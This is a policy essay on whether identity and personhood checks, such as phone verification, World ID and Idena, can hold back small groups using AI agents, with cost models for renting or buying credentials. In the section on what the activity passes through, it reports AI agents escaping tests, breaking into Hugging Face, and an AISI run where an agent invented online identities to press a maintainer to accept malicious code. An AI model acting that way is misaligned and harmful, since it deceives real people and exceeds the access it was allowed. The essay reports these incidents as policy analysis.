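In October 2025 Europol announced that police had seized 1,200 SIM devices and 40,000 active SIM cards in an operation centred on Latvia. The equipment came from a service that Europol linked to more than 49 million online accounts. The *Science* study's data end in July 2025, too early to show whether the seizure raised prices. I would be surprised by a lasting rise, because vendors listed millions of verifications for the United States and the United Kingdom alone, and other sellers can replace the lost cards.

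### The resale of World IDs

One person can easily get many phone numbers because nobody has to show their face. A World ID should cost more, since each one requires a different person to visit an Orb. In May 2023, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder’s Worldcoin Reportedly Perpetuates Black Market for Iris Data* relayed a report that people in China, where World did not operate, were paying as little as $30 for access obtained in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya.

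The company disputed part of the story. It said that nobody was selling iris scans, and that people had been paid to sign up and send the resulting World ID to a buyer's app. It put the problem at "a few hundred instances", at a time when it claimed more than 1.7 million sign-ups. That is a tiny share, but the figure includes only the cases the company had noticed.

World responded by changing the in-person sign-up and replacing fixed QR codes with ones that change. The Block reported that the company had also described a way for users to reclaim a World ID by having an Orb scan them again. This could have undermined the market, because buyers would have risked sellers taking the IDs back. But Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) wrote in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, a study of the Idena network, that as far as they knew, World had still not introduced this in December 2023.

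World ID's April 2026 redesign added account recovery. It also added session checks to confirm that the same verified person is still present, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. Zoom's face comparison goes further, because a buyer would need the seller in front of the camera during the call.

The evidence on later prices is poor. Basu (2026), in *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water*, reported on 28 April that the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT had alleged a black market in verified accounts. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* notes that widespread trading would raise doubts about the system's resilience. The allegation doesn't establish how many accounts were for sale or what they cost.

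Even if World IDs now sell for far less than $30, the check has not necessarily become easier to beat. World rewards sign-ups with its own cryptocurrency, so a buyer in 2023 was partly paying for a claim on future coins. By April 2026 a coin was worth about 25 cents. If the seller had already collected the reward, the account would be worth little except to someone who needed proof of personhood.

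### Idena, where operators paid people by the session

Idena, the network whose users all solve puzzles at the same time, shows what can happen once a system has made sales difficult. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman followed its accounts from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Their findings are critical of the network, although two of them had a reason to flatter it. Nikulin helped found Idena, and both he and Berman held its tokens.

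Every one to three weeks, Idena gave each user two minutes to solve six puzzles. It passed the narrow test of keeping out software, since bots failed to create false accounts during the period. The researchers estimate that an unusually quick person could keep up two accounts, or very rarely three.

Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up a fifth of everything an account earned. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked money, but doing so destroyed the account. This made buying an account risky, because a seller who had kept a copy of the key could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money as well.

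Operators started paying people for their time instead. A participant solved the puzzles at each session, while the operator held the key and collected the rewards. One Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take part or recruit others. An Indonesian operator had more than 1,400 paid accounts.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that ever contained more than 100 accounts, including some that reached that size after May 2022. All 31 showed signs that someone other than the participants had the keys. For example, accounts in the same pool made transactions simultaneously and sent their earnings to one wallet. Because money moved between pools, the researchers concluded that 23 operators ran all 31. In May 2022 these operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its rewards. The three largest operators controlled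 19% of the accounts. Operators' total share may be higher, since the analysis left out 84 smaller pools.

The work was attractive because wages were low. Rewards ranged from $1.60 to $98 per session, with a median of $14. The median hourly wage was $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, according to the study. An operator who paid the local rate could keep roughly $4 to $55 for each hour a participant worked.

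The study argues that most participants did not know what they were giving up, since there were almost no complaints or legal disputes of the kind that a real custody service would produce. Two large operators, with about 14% of all accounts, admitted paying people. This is convincing evidence that operators controlled the accounts, but weaker evidence about what participants understood. Some may have been happy to let someone else handle the technical work. Idena put warnings on the puzzle screen, but they had little effect.

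Idena was more successful at protecting its votes. From March 2021 it let operators group their accounts openly, so an operator with 1,000 accounts could run one server instead of 1,000. In return, each group had only one vote. By May 2022 groups of more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but 2.4% of the votes, while people on their own held 27% of the accounts and 89% of the votes. Operators agreed to this because they wanted the money more than the votes. An operator who wanted to win a vote would have had a reason not to group accounts openly.

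### People hired as fronts

Some checks require a person to appear repeatedly, so a group needs somebody who will keep turning up. The best-documented examples come from American prosecutions of people who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs.

In July 2025 a federal court sentenced an Arizona woman to 102 months in prison. According to the US Department of Justice, her scheme used 68 stolen American identities to deceive 309 American companies and two foreign ones. It brought in more than $17 million for her and for North Korea, or about $250,000 per identity. The scheme used each identity at four or five companies on average. The companies sent laptops to her home, believing that the workers lived there. Federal agents seized more than 90 laptops when they searched the home in October 2023.

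Those 68 people had not agreed to anything. In a separate case, three American men pleaded guilty in November 2025 to letting overseas workers use their real identities. The Justice Department said one of them, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others at least $3,450 and $4,500. The companies paid about $1.28 million in salaries, so the three men's known share was less than 5%. Two of them also took employers' drug tests on the workers' behalf, something an AI agent cannot do.

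These prices are far above those for phone numbers, and a model in *SoK* gives a similar result. A foreign adversary that had to maintain 6,200 identities under strict checks, some of them in person, would spend about $17 million a month, or roughly $2,800 per identity. Most of that would go to staff, since the model assumes that a fake identity card costs $200 and an employee is paid $4,000 a month.

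AI changes this calculation by doing more of the actual work. North Korea supplied trained programmers to do the jobs, but if AI agents could do most of the programming, five people might manage dozens of jobs themselves. They would still need someone to attend the interviews and take the drug tests.

Finding that person may also become easier. Since early 2026, AI agents have been able to use marketplaces to hire people for errands in the physical world. A group that uses one doesn't have to recruit anyone itself, but it still has to pay the person, who may talk to the police. The marketplace may also keep a record of who ordered the work.

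### The bill for 10,000 accounts

A simple model brings these prices together. Suppose a group needs N identities for T months. If each costs p to obtain and r a month to rent, the total is

C = N × (p + rT) + L

where L is the expected loss from detection. A purchase has no rent, so r is zero. The table shows the cost of 10,000 accounts at three prices. The third column assumes that nobody detects any of them, and the last assumes that the platform removes a fifth every month for a year and the group replaces them.

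| Price each | Comparable to | 10,000 accounts | With replacements for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | A British phone verification | $1,000 | $3,400 |
| $5 | A Japanese phone verification | $50,000 | $170,000 |
| $30 | A World ID in 2023 | $300,000 | $1,020,000 |

The removal rate is invented, and platforms may well remove accounts more slowly. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* found that they had acted on only 19.7% of the fraudulent accounts it identified.

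Besides the cost of replacing accounts, L includes q × F, where q is the probability that the group is caught and F is what it would then lose in fines, seized money and lost earnings. With a 2% chance of losing $1 million, the expected loss is $20,000. That is twenty times the price of 10,000 British verifications, but only a fifteenth of the price of 10,000 World IDs. So when accounts are cheap, enforcement can matter much more than the check.

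Renting credentials can soon cost more than buying them. A group that rents 10,000 Idena-style credentials, each needing a session every two weeks, has to pay for 260,000 sessions a year. At 36 cents a session, which is half an hour's pay at the Indonesian median, the annual rent is $93,600. If the group has to match Idena's median reward of $14, the rent is $3.64 million. The group can pay the lower rate only while participants don't know, or can't collect, what their credentials would earn them directly.

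### Why the last credential should cost more than the first

The model uses a constant price. This is reasonable for phone numbers, because a vendor can plug in more SIM cards, but less so for people. A group will start with friends, or with strangers who badly need the money, and then has to persuade people who are more reluctant or further away.

Suppose the first lender wants about $5 and each further lender wants one cent more than the last. A group that pays each lender their own asking price spends about $550 on 100 credentials, an average of $5.50. For 10,000 credentials it spends about $550,000, an average of $55. If those 10,000 lenders learn each other's prices and all demand the highest one, the group spends about $1.05 million.

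The risk of exposure also grows with the number of lenders. If each has an independent one in a thousand chance of reporting the scheme, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^N

which is 10% for 100 lenders, 63% for 1,000, and almost certain for 10,000. One report need not bring down the whole operation, since a lender may know only a middleman. But a group that uses middlemen has to pay them, and they know more than the lenders do.

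The price of each additional credential probably rises, but Idena suggests that it rises more slowly than one might hope. Operators on Idena found hundreds of people in places where a few dollars was good pay, and some of them recruited others. Sharing a server also made each extra account cheaper to run. A group may therefore be able to rent a great many credentials before it notices the price rising.

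### Why a lender can take the credential back

If Ana rents out her personhood credential, she can pass the enrolment check again, so an issuer with a working recovery process can cancel the rented credential and give her a new one. The renter can't enforce the deal in court.

This limits what a buyer should pay. If a credential earns its user v dollars a month, and the lender has a probability h of reclaiming it at the end of each month, the expected earnings are

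v + v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v/h

A credential that gives its buyer $5 of value a month is worth at most $50 if the buyer has a 10% chance of losing it each month, and at most $10 if that chance is 50%. Making credentials easy for their original holders to recover can therefore lower the resale price by making them less useful to buyers, so a low price doesn't prove that a check is weak.

A renter can reduce the risk by paying in instalments, so that Ana loses income if she takes the credential back. Something close to this happened on Idena. Instalments work less well once the account becomes valuable. If the group has spent a year building an audience of 50,000 under Ana's credential, she can threaten to reclaim it and ask for much more than the original rent.

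## Would the checks hold back small groups that use AI?

The price of other people's credentials matters only to a group that needs them. Five people who want to write software can do it under their own names, but five people who want to look like a crowd can't. The claim that identity checks would durably bind such a group rests on six premises:

1. The activity has to pass through a check.
2. Passing the check takes something that AI cannot supply.
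3. People who have that thing will not lend it cheaply in the numbers the group needs.
4. Somebody discovers the lending and punishes it.
5. No unchecked route serves the group nearly as well.
6. Checks improve faster than the ways around them.

The two premises about lending can partly substitute for each other. If nobody will lend a credential, it hardly matters whether anyone watches for loans, and if services cancelled every borrowed credential within an hour, willing lenders would be of little use. The premises about avoiding or passing the check have no substitute, because a group that can do either doesn't need to borrow a credential.

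### Does the activity pass through a check?

Hadfield argues for registers on the assumption that most valuable activity involves somebody else, who can ask for a credential. Adler and colleagues list many services that could sensibly count people, including social networks, ticket sellers, aid agencies and governments that invite public comments. They cite a 2017 consultation by the US communications regulator in which bots submitted nearly 18 million comments. If each comment had required a separate credential, whoever ran the bots would have needed nearly 18 million credentials.

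But a service can require a credential only if its users can get one. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that Tools for Humanity plans to cut back in most of its markets and concentrate on five countries, building up use in a few cities first. A San Francisco ticket seller may then decide to require a World ID, but a worldwide forum that did so would still lose most of its members.

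A group can also break into systems instead of using services that check identity, as the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did in July 2026. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases, including a break-in at a real website.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

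AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards that ordinary customers can't remove. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that most of the unauthorised actions came from an agent built on a single model. AISI found no resulting harm, and it doesn't know how far that agent understood that its targets were real, or how often agents would act this way elsewhere. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can invent people and use them, but we can't infer much from it about how common this is.

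The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) adds that critics had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exaggerating the danger after their own incidents, and that this accusation is harder to make against a government institute.

If the site in the AISI case had required a personhood credential for each account, the agent could not have invented its supporters. It could still have submitted the code from one properly opened account, and somebody would still have had to read the code to reject it. Adler and colleagues had speculated in 2024 that agents might use many false personas to infiltrate the communities that maintain important software.

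### What AI cannot supply

Personhood credentials rely on two limits of AI, which cannot turn up in person or break good cryptography. Both limits look secure for now. But the checks that most people meet online still accept a photograph, a text-message code or a solved puzzle, and neither limit protects those.

Some checks that appear to test for a living person actually test for a skill. Idena, for example, has people solve puzzles in simultaneous sessions. Ohlhaver and colleagues warn that newer models may be able to solve these puzzles. If they can, holding the sessions simultaneously will not help, because an operator can run a thousand copies of a program at once.

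Attackers can also steal a key without breaking any cryptography. Agents that find security flaws could search an issuer's systems, where one success might yield many false credentials. Secure hardware slows theft from users, because a thief usually has to attack one phone at a time. A breach of an issuer is the greater risk. Adler and colleagues recommend independent audits of issuers, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

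Commercial pressure may weaken the physical part of the check as well. According to Biometric Update, Tools for Humanity wants to adapt the Orb for self-service, which would make enrolment cheaper and more convenient. Self-service would also remove the staff who could notice the same person returning repeatedly. Wang and colleagues thought these staff should enforce limits on repeated attempts.

### Would people lend, and would anyone catch them?

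A person has good reason not to lend a credential that also opens their own accounts. If the borrower breaks a site's rules, the site bans the lender, who can't come back under a new name. Each additional lender also tends to cost the group more and adds to its risk of exposure.

The privacy features weaken this deterrent. Because a credential produces a separate pseudonym for each service, Ana can lend her place on one service and keep her places on all the others. If she never uses a particular dating app, she can verify an account there, hand it over, and lose only the chance to join later.

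Adler and colleagues call operations built on such handovers "authentication farms" and compare them to services that pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA for a bot. A limit of one account per person makes each lender much less useful on any single site, but 1,000 lenders could still supply 1,000 accounts on each of 50 sites. If each lender cost $30 to recruit, each account would cost 60 cents.

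Idena's experience also suggests that a system can be insecure even when there is little black-market trade in its accounts. After the network made it risky to buy accounts outright, operators began paying people to take the tests. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore think open trade in credentials may be an early stage, followed by paid participation once an issuer stops the trade. World's improved recovery process might cause the same shift.

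Idena was a small network, though, with at most 15,778 participants, who could use their accounts for little besides earning rewards. Lending a credential needed for a bank account or medical care would be a much bigger decision. The supply of lenders may also be unreliable, because Idena's three largest operations shrank about as sharply as they had grown. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest that falling profits or participants reclaiming their accounts could explain the decline.

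Catching lenders is harder on a system with good privacy. Idena's public blockchain exposed its operators, but unlinkable pseudonyms would give an investigator much less evidence. A service can still watch how each account behaves. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that are active at all hours, but an operator could tell an agent to be active only during office hours.

Punishment depends heavily on where the lender lives. An American who lets a foreign worker use her name has good reason to fear prison, as the North Korean cases showed. The large Idena pools with known locations were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, which Ohlhaver and colleagues describe as combining cheap labour with a weak rule of law. Three countries are too few to tell whether weak courts or low wages attracted the operators. Either way, a lender in Indonesia is unlikely to be punished by a court in California.

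A service can suspend a borrowed credential without going to court. This hurts a lender who wanted to use the service, but not someone who verified an account only to sell it. The threat would be stronger if a ban on one service applied to others, but to share bans, services would have to link a person's accounts, which the credential is designed to prevent.

### Is there another way to the same end?

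A check can cost a group no more than the difference between the checked route and its best alternative. If an aim is worth V through the checked service and U through the best unchecked one, both after ordinary expenses, the most the check can take from the group is

V − U

Suppose a ring expects to earn $50,000 from fake reviews on the largest shopping site, or $10,000 on a smaller site with no checks. Even a perfect check on the large site would only push the ring to the smaller one, where it would earn $40,000 less but still make $10,000. If the same ring wants to rent computing power and can find an equally good supplier that doesn't check identity, the check costs it nothing.

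As with unregistered agents, the alternative usually works poorly for a group that needs to reach a particular audience but well for one that can choose among many sellers, especially if that group can pay from a software wallet or run its agents on its own hardware.

Unchecked services might become less attractive even without a law. Adler and colleagues draw on a result that economists call unravelling. If people can easily prove that their agents are trustworthy, they will, and others will start to treat a lack of proof as a warning. A seller might then demand a deposit from an unverified agent or decline to deal with it. But this works only if honest people can get the proof. While most of them lack a suitable credential, a seller can infer very little from a missing one.

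Reid and colleagues explain why the remaining routes are hard to close. They distinguish systems run by one organisation, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments where nobody has central authority. A company can refuse credentials to a rogue agent on its own network, and a card network can set conditions for its members, but effective control on the open internet requires cooperation among organisations that may have no dealings with one another.

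Governments are not close to requiring that cooperation. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* reports that congressmen introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act in the same week that American officials were urging other G20 countries to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation. The act's standards would be voluntary for most organisations. A group that needs only one willing supplier will probably be able to find one for years to come.

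### Which parts of a check last?

Whether checks stay ahead of evasion depends on what each part of the check relies on.

| Part of the check | Likely to last as AI improves? | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A picture or video of a document or face | No | Better forgeries |
| A puzzle | No | Software that solves it |
| The work of running many accounts | No | Agents that post and reply without staff |
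| A living body in a certain place | Yes | A paid, deceived or coerced person |
| A signature made with a protected key | Yes, if the cryptography is sound | A stolen key or corrupt issuer |
| A person's legal liability | Yes, where courts can reach them | Hiding, a front, or a doubtful chain of responsibility |

The work of running accounts used to serve as an unintended identity check. Adler and colleagues note that dependence on human labour limited the size and quality of deceptive campaigns. Suppose one employee could maintain twenty convincing personas. A thousand personas then required fifty employees, who had to be paid and might reveal the campaign. If agents write the posts, five people can run the thousand personas, and the campaign becomes much cheaper even if the price of accounts stays the same. A platform that keeps the same sign-up check therefore has less protection than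 before.

Attackers already change their internet addresses and browser settings to return after a ban, and security companies look for new ways to detect them. Adler and colleagues expect AI to help the attackers by reducing the work of starting again. Defenders can use AI too, but they have to notice when an old precaution is no longer enough. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved. Since AISI's whole job is to study advanced AI, an ordinary website could easily make the same mistake.

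Legislation is even slower. Axios reports that the Stop Rogue AI Act would give NIST a year after it became law to write standards. AI agents may have changed a good deal by the time anyone applies those standards.

Requiring a living body is a more durable check, but repeating it takes a lot of time. Idena asked each honest participant for about half an hour every one to three weeks, or roughly 9 to 26 hours a year. Few people would put up with that to use a forum. Most services will therefore want to check the body once, when someone opens an account, and then rely on passwords, phones and behaviour, which are more fragile ways to control who uses it.

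Legal liability is also durable, because an AI can't go to prison in its owner's place. But an AI can make it less clear what the owner intended. The agent in the AISI incident invented people without being told to. If a small group's agent did the same, the members might claim they had asked only for a legitimate result. A signed delegation could identify them, but a court would still have to decide whether they should have foreseen what happened.

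Stronger checks may also change which crimes people commit. Ohlhaver and colleagues mention research on Italian local politicians, who suffered more criminal violence after their pay went up. They interpret this to mean that bribery had become more expensive, so criminals turned to threats. By analogy, a group that can't buy credentials might steal them or force people to hand them over. One study of Italian politics is weak evidence for a forecast about digital identity, but it gives issuers good reason to plan for coercion before they succeed in stopping sales.

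### Six things a group might want to do

The table shows what the premises imply for five people who use AI agents, if they use their own names when that serves their purpose and the service carries out its check competently.

| Activity | Separate identities needed | Check in the way | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using mass accounts to sway opinion | Hundreds or thousands | Usually a phone code, rarely a personhood credential | A phone code raises costs. A credential limit binds if the platform requires it. |
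| Collecting one-per-person votes or payouts | One for each vote or payout | Official identification or a personhood credential | Binds in large votes. Often only raises costs for payouts. |
| Opening a company and its bank account | One, or a few | The company registry's rules and the bank's customer check | Irrelevant if the group uses its own names. Raises costs if it hides. |
| Doing remote contract work | One for each worker the client thinks it is hiring | Documents and interviews, sometimes a drug test | Irrelevant to work in the members' own names. Raises costs for false workers. |
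| Buying in bulk | One for each customer allowance | A limit per person, if there is one | Binds if resale profits are small. Otherwise raises costs or is irrelevant. |
| Writing software or doing research | None or one | Perhaps an account with an AI company | Irrelevant |

A personhood credential would matter most against mass accounts. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could still use one verified account to spread AI-written falsehoods, but argue that the posts would have trouble going viral without support from accounts that seem independent. That is probably true of a new account with no audience, but less true of a group that is entertaining enough to attract real followers or can afford to pay someone who already has them.

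A limit on accounts also catches deception that AI detectors miss. A thousand false accounts could promote a cause by reposting only what real people have written. None of the text would be machine-written, but readers would greatly overestimate how many people supported the cause.

An identity check is most likely to hold back a small group in a large vote, as long as the organisers accept only one issuer or check for duplicates between issuers. A group losing a club poll by 100 votes needs 101 more to win, which would cost $505 at an invented price of $5 per borrowed credential. To overturn a margin of 100,000 votes, the group would have to find more than 100,000 people to lend credentials and hope that none of them talked.

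A payout is harder to protect than a vote because the money helps pay for the fraud. If each person can claim $14, an operator can give a lender $2, keep $12, and use the profit to recruit more people. Someone buying votes has to find the money elsewhere. The organisers of a payout could reduce the problem by making sure people know they can claim the full $14 themselves, although Idena's warnings to its participants had little success.

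**Companies and bank accounts.** A company needs far fewer people than a fake crowd does. One member of the group can be the company's director and owner, and the company can then run a thousand agents. However carefully the bank checks her passport, that doesn't limit how much work the agents can do. The liveness and agent checks that Singal describes in World's banking package would not stop the director either, because she is a live person and the agents are hers.

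Her name does give investigators a lead if the company commits fraud. A group that expects this would have to pay someone to act as a front, so the check could hold the group back if the planned fraud was small or the front had to meet bank staff repeatedly.

**Remote work.** Five people could hold 20 to 25 jobs under their own names if AI agents did most of the work and each person worked for four or five companies, the rate per identity in the North Korean scheme. Some employers would object to an employee with four other jobs, but that would be a contract dispute, since the identity check would have correctly identified the employee. A worker barred from the job by sanctions has to pose as someone else, and still needs someone to stand in at interviews and drug tests.

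When a group buys in bulk to resell, its profit per item determines how much it can pay people to lend their credentials. If a seller allows four concert tickets per person and each resells at a $50 profit, one borrowed credential brings in $200, so the group can pay the lender $50 and keep $150. If the product is a discounted toy with a resale profit of $2, four of them bring in only $8, far less than the lender's $50 fee. When the seller sets no limit per person, the group has no reason to borrow credentials.

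**Software and research.** Five people can do this work with their own accounts, however many agents they run, and they need only one account to offer a contribution to somebody else's project. Fake supporters might make reviewers trust the contribution more easily, as the agent in the AISI incident apparently intended, but careful review would protect the project whether or not the supporters were real.

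AI lets each member of a small group do more work, and it lets the group pretend to have more members. Identity checks can prevent much of the pretence, but they don't limit how much work each member can do. Much of the disagreement about these checks arises because supporters are thinking mainly of fake crowds, while sceptics are thinking of everything else a small group can now do.

### When a small price rise is enough

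Many attackers use false accounts because they are cheap, and would do something else if the profit disappeared. Suppose a spam account costs 10 cents and earns 20 cents before the platform removes it. A ring with 10,000 accounts makes $1,000. If a new check adds 15 cents to the cost of each account, the ring loses $500 and has good reason to stop.

In this case the check constrains spammers even though every lender will sell the use of their credential. A spammer profits only if an account earns more than it costs, and for a great deal of spam the margin is probably thin. Sceptics who point to a working black market sometimes overlook this.

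Some indirect evidence suggests that abusers may spend very little compared with the harm they cause, which is when a modest extra cost does the most good. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, and a 2012 estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers $20 billion. The two figures can't be compared directly, because they cover different years and activities, and much spam needs no newly registered account.

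Charging everyone is a crude way to raise the cost. Adler and colleagues object that fees fall hardest on people with low incomes and do little to stop the most profitable abuse. A refundable deposit can avoid part of this problem. Proof of Humanity requires a deposit and a video from each applicant. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, the system returns the deposit if verification succeeds, but a member who successfully challenges a false application can claim it.

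If the deposit is $20 and reviewers catch a quarter of false applications, a cheat loses an average of $5 per attempt, or $50,000 over ten thousand attempts. An honest applicant gets the deposit back unless somebody wrongly upholds a challenge, but a person who can't spare $20 for a few days may never apply.

The benefit may not last. In the spam example, the new check raised the total cost of an account to 25 cents. If better AI lets the account hold convincing conversations and earn 40 cents, the ring makes 15 cents per account, more than it made before the check. Platforms would then have to raise the cost again or remove accounts sooner. Raising the cost of an account is therefore a good way to fight bulk abuse today, but how long it works depends on how much each account can earn.

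### Large firms and honest small groups

World argues that its check protects the weak. According to Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, World's white paper says that without proof of human, influence concentrates among people who can afford bots and purchased accounts. Tying participation to real people would stop them from drowning out everyone else. The article responds that World promises to empower individuals while seeking an extraordinarily central position for itself.

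Both points are sound, and others besides the issuer gain power. Adler and colleagues worry about large online services too, because these decide which credentials to accept. An issuer may also decide which services can use its credentials. In India, for example, private services have to apply to the government before they can identify people through Aadhaar, the national identity system. A large bank can handle the application as routine business, but a new company with three employees may have to delay its launch.

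Biometric Update also describes a different approach, proposed by Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity. He argues that a publicly governed system should provide the foundation, and private bodies should issue their own credentials on top of it. This would give people political and legal ways to challenge a refusal. It would also give the government more power, so it would do little to protect someone the government wants to exclude.

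Certification favours large firms because they can spread its fixed cost over more business. World's new pricing could also favour them. Biometric Update reports that World IDs will stay free for users, while the applications that verify them will pay fees. A popular dating service may be able to negotiate a good rate or pass the fee on to subscribers, but a free forum run by volunteers has fewer ways to manage the cost.

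The Stop Rogue AI Act could create another fixed cost for federal contractors. According to Axios, its standards would cover inventories as well as tamper-proof logs of agents' actions. These are reasonable requirements for an agent with access to government files. But maintaining the records could take up a noticeable share of someone's week at a five-person contractor, while a large competitor already employs people to do it.

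Limits per person may restore the advantage of having more people, which AI had reduced. If a website lets the agents of each verified person make 100 requests an hour, five people can make 500, while a company with 10,000 employees could make a million if it persuaded all of them to use their credentials for its work. The site could forbid this, but it would have difficulty telling whether an employee's agent was shopping for her or for her employer. A three-person firm might therefore lose to a larger competitor even if it had better software.

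A vote is meant to give 10,000 people more weight than five, but that is harder to justify for access to a commercial service. A site could sell extra capacity to any customer on the same terms. This may or may not help the five, who would then need money instead of employees.

Mistaken bans also hurt small groups more than large ones. Adler and colleagues point out that a service with personhood credentials can keep out benign users who broke a rule by accident, as well as the people it meant to exclude. A small firm that makes most of its sales on one marketplace may not survive a long appeal if the marketplace suspends its owner's credential. A large seller will usually have other sales channels and a contact at the marketplace.

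Honest small groups would also gain something from the checks. Fake reviewers can ruin a new restaurant more easily than an established chain, and ticket resellers compete with individual fans. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions. If an issuer offered them a credential that was easier to obtain, some could use services that now turn them away.

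The harm to small groups comes mainly from certification, fees and quotas, and much less from asking each person to hold one free credential. Services could reduce this harm by requiring certification only from operators whose agents exceed a certain volume of activity. An honest hobbyist would stay below the threshold without trying. Five fraudsters could also stay below it, but if the service counted activity per person, they would have to stop operating in bulk there or find other people to lend them their identities.
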